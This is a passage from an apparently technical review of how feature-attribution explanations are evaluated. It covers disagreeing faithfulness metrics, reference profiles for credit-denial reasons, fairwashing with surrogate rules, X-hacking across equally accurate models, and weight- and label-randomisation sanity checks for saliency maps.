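| FashionMNIST | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |

On the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, a researcher could make any of the three methods win, though Kernel SHAP won only narrowly (19.55 to 19.95). On two other datasets, the winner never changed.

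Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a defence, which is to rank the explainers under every accepted setting and average the ranks. First, second and third place count as 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Across all datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, so the gradient finished last despite usually winning under the default settings. The ranks varied far too much between settings for the gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP to be meaningful. The averages also suggest that the search missed some reversals. On ImageNet the gradient averaged 0.41, which is worse than coming second every time, so it must have come last under some settings, even though it won in all four columns above. The search can miss such reversals because it maximises differences in total score, which don't always correspond to changes in rank.

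Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but it takes 18 evaluations instead of one. Someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and adding several similar ones would skew the average toward their scores.

*Back to the Baseline* proves that the choice of replacement matters even for a linear model. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$, setting it to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, while adding noise changes it by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 5. Setting each to zero changes the output by 3 and 5, so the second looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first looks more important. Zeroing therefore favours occlusion and integrated gradients, which measure how much a feature contributed to the output, while noise favours plain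 gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to the feature. The same paper tested more than 15 explainers on a ResNet-50 network and found that their deletion rankings depended heavily on the replacement. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution.

### Why metrics disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed statistics that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They applied them to a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, with four explainers and an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network. They removed pixels from 10,000 images, either most important first or least important first. A faithful saliency map should score well with both orders.

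When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best if the gaps were filled with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they were filled with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking, so that the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, scored best. A developer who used only this second removal order would have concluded that an edge detector was among the best explanations of the network.

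Tomsett and colleagues think two effects contributed to the reversal. Edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour loses little information. Gradient times input and SHAP also assign negative importance to some pixels, and the test removed those first. These negative values seem to have been unreliable on images that the network classified with near-total confidence. The two explainers did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or lower.

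Rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the rankings for different images actually differ, $D_o$, with how much they would differ by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - D_o / D_e$$ Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over 10,000 images can therefore be very precise and still be a poor guide to which explanation is best for one particular image. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, and they present the results as showing what can go wrong, not how often it does.

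Noisy measurement could account for some of this, but metrics can disagree even when nobody has measured anything inaccurately. Shanklin and colleagues prove it with a model of four features, rescaled here so that the outputs are probabilities:

| Features present | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 |
| B, C, D | 0.40 |
| A, C, D | 0.85 |
| A, B, D | 0.90 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 |
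| A, B | 0.05 |
| B, C | 0.35 |
| C, D | 0.30 |
| A, D | 0.25 |

Three explanations give the features different attributions. Infidelity here is the average squared error of the attributions when features are removed one at a time. For the other two metrics, the rationale is the top two features.

| Explanation | Attributions to A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) |
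|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own. Removing A, for example, lowers the probability by 0.60. But with only A and B present, the probability is just 0.05, so this explanation has the worst sufficiency. It also has the worst comprehensiveness, because removing C and D lowers the probability more than removing A and B. Each explanation scores best on one metric. The model isn't pathological, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

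Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of highlighted words doesn't determine what the claim is. It could be that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so collecting more data won't make the two metrics agree. On this view, someone has to choose a metric by asking what readers will take the explanation to mean, and then defend the choice.

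This explains the four-feature example well, but it shouldn't excuse every disagreement. If one of two removal orders gives a high score to an edge detector, the choice between them is hard to defend as a difference in meaning. Some popular scores don't measure faithfulness in any sense of the word. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that complexity and sparseness scores tended to favour deliberately corrupted explanations over intact ones.

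### The reasons on a credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues examine a setting where the choice has legal consequences. When a US creditor rejects an applicant, the official interpretation of Regulation B requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered", but it doesn't prescribe a method for selecting those reasons.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which factors to name in a credit denial notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It calculates each factor's Shapley value for the change from the reference values to the applicant's, and the notice names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best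 on a faithfulness metric that correlates the named factors with changes in the model's output. A creditor could therefore report a perfect score on that metric, but the score would only confirm that the software had applied the method correctly.

The choice of reference profile can change which factor an explanation gives as the main reason. In an invented model, the log-odds of default rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit in use, and by 0.5 for each recent credit inquiry. An applicant uses 80% of their credit and has five inquiries. Relative to a very strong profile (20% and two inquiries), credit use contributes 3.0 and inquiries 1.5. Relative to someone who barely qualified (70% and three inquiries), credit use contributes 0.5 and inquiries 1.0, so the main reason changes from credit use to inquiries.

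The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their method with a strong reference profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature, though they also discuss others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is meant to help people see where they fell short, and one of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

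They find it harder to settle how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
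| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. The applicant would have no reason to check the credit-use figure, even if it was a clerical error. Ranking factors by the last column can also fail. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues let creditors choose the reference and the rule but ask them to justify the choice. Without that justification, a creditor could try several combinations and keep the one that produces the least awkward reasons.

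### Surrogates that look fair

Surrogate fidelity, here the share of decisions that match the original model's, also allows manipulation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company whose customers sue over discriminatory decisions. The company responds with a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of its model's decisions but treats the groups more equally than the model does.

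Their software, LaundryML, searches for such lists by minimising

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the original model give different decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The weight $\beta$ controls how much unfairness counts, and $\lambda$ controls how much $K$ counts. LaundryML produces 50 candidate lists for each choice of weights, and the company can pick from them.

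The originals were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One predicted high income from census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and the other predicted reoffending from Florida court records, with race as the sensitive attribute. From the lists that at least halved the unfairness, Aïvodji and colleagues took the one with the highest fidelity:

| Dataset | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rules | Fidelity |
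|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the original income model and the least important in the rules. The second result is less alarming than the first, because an auditor might well object to an explanation that gets a quarter of the decisions wrong.

High fidelity offers little protection because a surrogate can hide a gap between groups by changing few decisions. Suppose a third of the people are women, and their rate of favourable decisions is 13 percentage points below the men's. A surrogate that changes the decision from unfavourable to favourable for 13% of the women removes the gap. That is only 4.3% of all the people, so fidelity could still be 95.7%.

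Explanations of single decisions are even easier to manipulate, because the surrogate only has to agree with the model about one person. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 rejected women in the income data. When they gave fairness a high weight, they found for each woman a set of rules that agreed with the model's decision about her and had no measured unfairness among similar people.

The 2019 experiments suggested that fidelity falls slightly for people outside the group suing, which might have given auditors a way to detect fairwashing. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using four datasets, several kinds of model and four definitions of fairness. They built linear surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the original models. Fidelity stayed above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on the Florida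 court records and 90% on credit-card defaults. Fidelity was about as high for people outside the group, and surrogates built for one model also matched other models trained on the same task. The surrogates had not overfitted to the people suing, so a fidelity check on fresh data would not reveal the problem. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest instead computing the whole range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates, which would show an auditor how much freedom the company had in choosing one.

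### What a close surrogate can miss

A surrogate can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, which sounds like a good explanation. Here is how well each model predicted the actual costs:

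| Model | $R^2$ on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network closely but missed everything that made the network better than an ordinary linear model. This had to happen. Let $y$ be the true cost, $f$ the network, $h$ the best linear fit to $y$, and $g$ the best linear fit to $f$. If the same data are used throughout, Pythagoras's theorem gives

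$$R^2(g, y) = R^2(h, y) - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(h-g)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

so a linear surrogate can tie with the best linear model but never beat it, whatever its fidelity. The difference $h - g$ is the part of the network's error that a linear model could have predicted. Here it accounts for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of a total network error of 0.13. That is a lot of easily correctable error for a well-trained network. The surrogate's loss to the linear model may therefore partly reflect how this network was trained, but its failure to capture the network's advantage doesn't.

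Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in those districts, but more accurately than the network in the richest 10%. Its fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so the score did not show the change.

The surrogate can still be a faithful account of most of the network's behaviour. But it can mislead people who use it to learn about insurance costs or house prices, or to understand why the network outperforms a simpler model. Tuning the surrogate from 0.90 to 0.92 would not help with either task.

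### Searching among equally accurate models

A researcher can also keep the explainer and its settings fixed and choose a different model to explain. Many models can predict the same data about equally well while relying on different features. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) studied how easily someone could search these models for an explanation they wanted. The name comes from p-hacking, which is trying many statistical analyses and reporting those that give a significant result.

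One study trained a random forest with default settings on each of 23 public datasets and used SHAP to identify the forest's most important feature. Automated model-building software then ran for an hour to look for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer in the top three. The search found none for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model ranked the feature below the top three. On heart disease data, choosing a different model could also reverse the apparent effect of a person's height.

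A directed search, which optimised accuracy and the unwanted feature's SHAP value together, was faster. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of those. In a longer experiment on the four most important features of each dataset, 12 hours of searching found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 features.

Sharma and colleagues trace the difference to redundancy. If two features carry the same information, a model can rely on either without losing accuracy, so importance can shift from one to the other. In their simulations, they could reverse the SHAP values of a redundant feature but not those of a feature with unique information. An analyst could check whether a feature is redundant before treating its importance as a finding.

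SHAP may describe each of these models correctly, so better faithfulness scores wouldn't expose the selection. An analyst misleads readers by presenting one model's explanation as a fact about the data without mentioning the equally accurate models that contradict it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers rerun the search, plot the explanations of all the good models and see where the reported one falls. An extreme value would be suspicious, though a reviewer's search may not cover the same models as the original analysis.

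### Manipulation and ordinary trial and error

Most of these experiments involve someone deliberately looking for a misleading result, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Sharma and colleagues state that they have no evidence of X-hacking in practice. Fairwashing is the clearest case of intent, because LaundryML includes unfairness in its objective. There is no particular reason why tuning for fidelity alone would produce a surrogate that hides discrimination. But a developer choosing among equally faithful surrogates might in good faith prefer the one that looks most reasonable, which could have a similar effect.

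Honest researchers can more easily cause the other problems by accident. Switching from one standard replacement to another was enough to move LRP from last to first on MNIST, and someone who made that switch after a disappointing first result might sincerely believe they had fixed the test. Where almost every accurate model drops a certain feature, an analyst who picks the most accurate one will probably report that the feature is unimportant. A successful X-hack would produce the same result, so readers can't infer anyone's motives from the explanation alone.

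The best evidence about ordinary practice comes from *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026), which examined recent versions of integrated gradients that use image generators. These versions replace the straight line from a black image with a curved path from random noise, and their developers credited the curved paths with large gains. But the developers had changed both the starting image and the path. When Kavak and Wachinger kept the new starting images and straightened the paths, the results stayed the same or improved. A straight line from simple random noise, with no generator, matched or beat the generative methods in all six combinations of dataset and classifier.

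One of these methods, DiffIG, steers its path with a reward trained on the metric that its developers used to test it. Kavak and Wachinger report that DiffIG kept 96–99% of its best score with the steering turned off, so in this case the direct tuning did little. The developers of these methods compared a complicated method with a weak version of the old one and misjudged which change had helped, but nothing suggests that any of them meant to mislead. Kavak and Wachinger are promoting their own method, which averages over several random starting images, but others can easily repeat their controls.

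More open reporting would help guard against both honest and dishonest selection. Sharma and colleagues suggest that researchers publish their analysis plans in advance, with enough detail to cover the models and settings an automated search could try. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes an explainer built to optimise insertion and deletion scores, and reports those scores with two different pixel replacements. It also measures how further replacements change the scores, so readers can check whether a lead depends on one convenient setting.

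## Sanity checks that randomise the model or its training labels

The scores discussed so far mostly keep the model fixed and change the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps the image fixed and replaces the trained model with one that has learned nothing useful about the image. If the saliency map barely changes, it can't depend on what the trained model learned. These checks remove no pixels, so they avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs and might expose a tuned explanation that scores well on deletion for the wrong reasons.

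### Randomising weights and labels

The weight-randomisation test has a cascading version and an independent one. In the cascading version, the experimenter resets the layer nearest the output to random values and makes a new map, then does the same with the next layer down, and continues until the whole network is random. In the independent version, the experimenter resets one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on each layer. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

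The label-randomisation test compared maps of the same test images from two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which a network can do only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a network retrained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses produced the same maps as the original network, those maps could not have been showing how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

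They measured similarity in four ways. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated once with signed attributions and once with absolute values, compares the order of the pixels in two maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth measure compares the directions of their edges. All four scores were close to zero when real maps were compared with random noise.

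| Explainer | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but map still covers most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass. Guided backpropagation fails, and so does guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. They also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. After they reset all its weights to random values, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the original.

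### Maps that look like edge detection

An edge detector uses neither the model nor its training data, but its outlines look much like some saliency maps and often fall on features that seem relevant to the label. Someone who expects a bird classifier to rely on the bird's features will find such an outline convincing. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that visual inspection is a poor guide to whether a map depends on the model.

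In an integrated gradients map of one picture, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the signed rank correlation with the original map had fallen to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline. Gradient times input similarly multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. On MNIST the background is black, with a value of zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. Two maps made from unrelated random gradients will therefore both show the digit.

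The network's architecture can also produce edges in an explanation map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter outputs are positive. This pattern is the same throughout a flat area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even when the filter is random.

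In the published reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), one reviewer objected to treating the resemblance between explanations and an edge detector's output as a failure of the explanation methods. The reviewer argued that a network with one filter layer is a sort of edge detector, so an accurate explanation of it might well show edges. The reviewer also doubted the label test, because the features that help a network memorise a picture could also help it classify the picture. The resemblance is a good reason to distrust visual inspection, but the evidence that guided backpropagation ignores the weights comes from randomising them.

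### When a map counts as changed

Integrated gradients passes the weight test only if the experimenter keeps the signs of its attributions instead of taking absolute values. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, credit this observation to a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors. Their objection to absolute values seems right, since a pixel that counts against a prediction has a different role from one that supports it. Adebayo and colleagues' decision to count Grad-CAM as passing is questionable, because on Inception v3 its SSIM scores clustered at the top of the range with those of the two methods that failed.

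An experiment in *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows an even larger disagreement. The paper presents an image classifier with built-in explanations and compares maps for 28 images before and after full randomisation. The comparison includes RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' explainer, which averages random masks weighted by the model's confidence.

| Explainer | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% (chance is about 0.10) |
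|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Built-in explanations | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE's maps are almost independent of the model when measured by cosine similarity, but they change as much as possible when measured by the overlap of the most important patches. Integrated gradients changes least of the three methods on the overlap measure. Smooth maps tend to have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places, so the cosine column is probably the misleading one here. But a developer who reported only one column could determine which method came out best by choosing the column.

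Binder and colleagues identified a more basic flaw, which is that noise gets excellent scores. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with average values $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{k + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}\cdot\frac{h + 2ab}{h + a^2 + b^2}$$

where $h$ and $k$ are small constants. If an explainer outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero. The first fraction is then tiny, and the explainer appears highly sensitive to the model. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which probably accounts for part of their success on this test.

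Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on three ImageNet networks, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about guided backpropagation depending on whether they altered the image or the network. The occlusion result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation gives better explanations, because occlusion has its own problems, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

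### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues give three reasons why even a perfectly faithful map should keep some of its structure during the cascade. One is that the lower layers are still intact at first. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake behind a fish, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay blank in the map.

Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer. When Binder and colleagues reset one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. An explanation of those scores should therefore change little as well.

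The third reason is that strong activations tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of active units, and every activation in one group is at least $K$ times any activation in the other. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit in the next layer is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan K}{\pi}$$

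which is about 3% for $K = 10$. The parts of the image that strongly activated the trained lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, even though the layers above them are now meaningless.

A faithful map should therefore change only up to a point, and an explainer can exceed that limit by adding noise. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes at all, and never to rank explainers that pass. Their arguments are weaker when every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps did not change even then.

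### The influence of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a random network might respond to the digit in an MNIST image because the image contains nothing else. The maps for the trained and random networks would then match even if both maps were correct.

They designed tasks in which a trained network must use different information from an untrained one. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Another task put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the network trained on this task, and both pictures for a random network. The method therefore passed the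 sanity check, as did the plain gradient.

Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over tasks. With $S(x; M)$ for the map of image $x$ under model $M$, $M_t$ for the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ for the random model, they measure the effect of the model by

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

where $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that an image like $x$ came from task $t$. For ordinary digits, they combined normal digit recognition with an artificial task, detecting whether someone had deleted the bottom half of the digit. Guided backpropagation gave a difference of about zero on the normal task and a large one on the artificial task, so the average wasn't zero.

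This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. This result is less helpful for debugging an ordinary digit classifier, where the difference is still about zero. The evidence also consists of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld inspected by eye, though they knew what the correct maps should look like.

The results also depend on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested integrated gradients with and without its multiplication by the input. On Inception, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the original maps and those from the randomised network. On a BERT sentiment classifier, randomisation changed the attributions almost completely in both versions, with a typical cosine similarity near zero. BERT represents each word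 as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues add up the attributions over that list to get one score per word. They think positive and negative values cancel in the sum, so no visible trace of the input remains.

Part of the contrast comes from measuring similarity with SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The image maps' rank correlation with the originals also fell to about zero after the first layer was randomised. Either way, a result from photographs can't show whether an explainer is safe for text.

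### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. Their smooth version adds slight noise to the image 50 times, averages the resulting maps and then compares the averages, so an explainer gets less credit for being noisy. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so the lower layers don't stay intact while the upper ones are randomised. Averaging made plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which itself averages gradients over noisy copies, look much less sensitive to the model, but it barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between explainers shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

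Their efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It calculates the entropy $\xi$ of each map's values, which is high when the values spread evenly over many levels and low when most are alike. With $e$ for the original map and $\hat e$ for the map after full randomisation, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A random network has more disordered outputs, so its explanation should be more disordered too, and a higher score is better. Under this test, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. Purely random maps scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but they still outranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP in some settings.

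Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test was, checking whether its results stayed stable under trivial disturbances and changed under severe ones. The original test was fairly unreliable, scoring between 0.52 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 16 combinations of network, dataset and explainers. The improvements were modest: each revised version scored higher in 12 of the 16 combinations, often by less than the spread between runs.

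The explanations from all ten explainers in this study changed to some extent when the network was randomised. Hedström and colleagues therefore say that all ten pass the yes-or-no version of the test, the only version Binder and colleagues consider sound.

### Whether the checks catch a tuned explanation

The checks catch explanations that no longer depend on the model after tuning. The constant explanation that gets a perfect score for stability would fail. An edge detector would fail too, although it ranked near the top when Tomsett and colleagues scored explanations by removing the least important pixels first. Someone tuning for stability or smoothness alone has good reason to run a randomisation test.

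But an explanation can depend on the model without describing how it works. For example, an explainer could convert the model's weights into a single number, use it to seed a random-number generator, and fill the map with the output. The map would be reproducible, but resetting any layer or retraining on shuffled labels would produce an unrelated one. This explainer would pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests without explaining anything about the model.

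A complementary test would expose this trick. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes changing a model without changing its behaviour, so that any change in the explanation counts as a fault. For example, in a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. This leaves the network's answers the same but changes the seed, and therefore the map.

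The explainer could get around that by using the model's rounded output for the image as its seed. The map would then change when the output changed and otherwise stay the same. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a second check, shuffling the image's pixels, but this wouldn't help because the output, and therefore the map, would usually change as expected.

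A deletion test would reject this random map, so the thought experiment shows only that randomisation tests are not enough on their own. Tuned explanations are harder to rule out because they already score well on deletion or a similar measure. Many of them also change almost automatically when the model changes, because beam search, LIME and RISE get all their information by running the model on altered inputs, and different outputs lead to different explanations.

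In an extreme example from *Playing the network backward* (2026), fully randomising a ResNet-50 meant that its output no longer depended on which parts of the image LIME and Kernel SHAP removed. Both explainers therefore produced constant maps. The experimenters count such maps as having zero similarity to the originals, so both explainers passed perfectly, but this doesn't show how good their maps were for the trained network. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every explainer in the comparison passed full randomisation.

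Known failures of tuning would probably pass these checks too. Zhang and McMillan's optimised maps depended little on the features behind the original prediction, but their optimiser follows the network's gradients, so it would find different masks for a random network. A method that encodes each predicted digit by selecting a pixel reserved for it would also produce different explanations. If the random network gave nearly every image the same label, the selected pixel would change for about nine images in ten.

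### A score-optimised explainer put through the tests

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained small networks, called maskers, to mark the important part of an image. The training objective rewarded masks that let a classifier recognise the image from the marked part alone and left it uncertain when given only the rest. These two criteria resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They trained one masker on a single fixed ResNet-50 and a second on a changing pool of classifiers, which should make it harder for the masker to exploit the quirks of any one classifier.

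Both maskers passed the weight test and ROAR. The results of the label test, in which lower similarity is better, were:

| Masker trained with | Rank correlation, absolute values | SSIM | Similarity of edge directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | −0.07 | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| A pool of classifiers | 0.13 | 0.022 | 0.52 |

Phang and colleagues describe the similarity as low. That holds for the first two measures, but the edge directions were still fairly similar.

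The second masker's pass is more informative. Phang and colleagues warn that this masker looks for every region that *any* classifier might use, and so may be inadequate for explaining a specific classifier. It still passed, and it did better than the other masker on ROAR. Because it takes the classifier's internal activations as input, scrambling the classifier would almost certainly change its output, whether or not it explained the trained classifier well.

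Phang and colleagues also found that maskers trained only to damage a fixed classifier's predictions were extremely poor at locating objects. They ran the sanity checks only on their final models, so we don't know whether the checks would have picked out these worse maskers.

The result can also depend on whether researchers retrain the explainer for the randomised classifier. A trained explainer that receives only the image will produce the same map after the classifier's weights change, so it fails the check unless they retrain it, in which case it will probably pass. A paper that reports a pass for a trained explainer should therefore state whether the explainer was retrained.

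### What a pass and a fail establish

If a map fails the test on a fully random network, it can't distinguish that network from the trained one, at least for those images and by that measure. This is a serious problem for anyone using the map to find errors in the model. The failure is conclusive only if the two networks use different parts of the image, which Yona and Greenfeld's tasks guarantee and MNIST doesn't. If only some layers are random, faithful maps of the two networks may need to be moderately similar.

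Passing these checks shows only that something about the model affects the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this as a condition that even the most naive explainer should satisfy, and Sarpong and Commey likewise call the checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, plain gradients pass them but did no better than random pixels on ROAR.

Researchers often read more into a pass than the test supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) loads unrelated weights into a face recogniser, gets nonsense maps, and concludes that its explainer can produce meaningful interpretations. *SUNY* (2023) bases its explainer on what is necessary and sufficient for a prediction, and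 its evidence of a pass is a set of maps for one example image.

Even a clear result can be uninformative. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), the rank correlation fell from 1 to 0 on photographs of birds and aircraft when the experimenters reset the vectors that represent each class, and accuracy fell from about 92% to 1.5%. These explanations consist of terms that add up to the model's score for a class, so once the reset had made the scores meaningless, the terms were very unlikely to keep their order. The exact match between the sum of the terms and the score is better evidence for the explanations than the randomisation test.

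*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a paper on reading a model's internal units, uses its null tests more cautiously. It requires the tests to be passed before anyone interprets the results, and doesn't use the tests for ranking.

### Designing an explainer to pass

Developers began designing explainers to pass the checks soon after the checks appeared. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, start from gradient times input and calculate a map for every possible label. Each pixel then goes to the label with the strongest claim on it:

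1. If the pixel's score for the predicted label is positive, keep it only if no other label gives the pixel a higher score.
2. If the score is negative, keep it only if no other label gives the pixel a lower score.
3. Set all the other pixels to zero.

In a random network, the predicted label has no particular advantage over the others at any pixel. With 1,000 labels, it should win only one or two pixels in a thousand, so the map goes almost blank. Gupta and Arora saw this when they reset any layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet network. In a trained network, the predicted label usually has a much higher score than the others, and enough pixels remain to leave a recognisable map.

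This competition is a sensible idea, because a pixel that supports every label equally doesn't explain why the network chose one of them. But the method passes the check because of how it changes the map of a random network, and nobody needs to explain a random network. Gupta and Arora describe their maps for trained networks as comparable in quality to those of gradient times input, so the method could pass without clearly improving the maps that matter.

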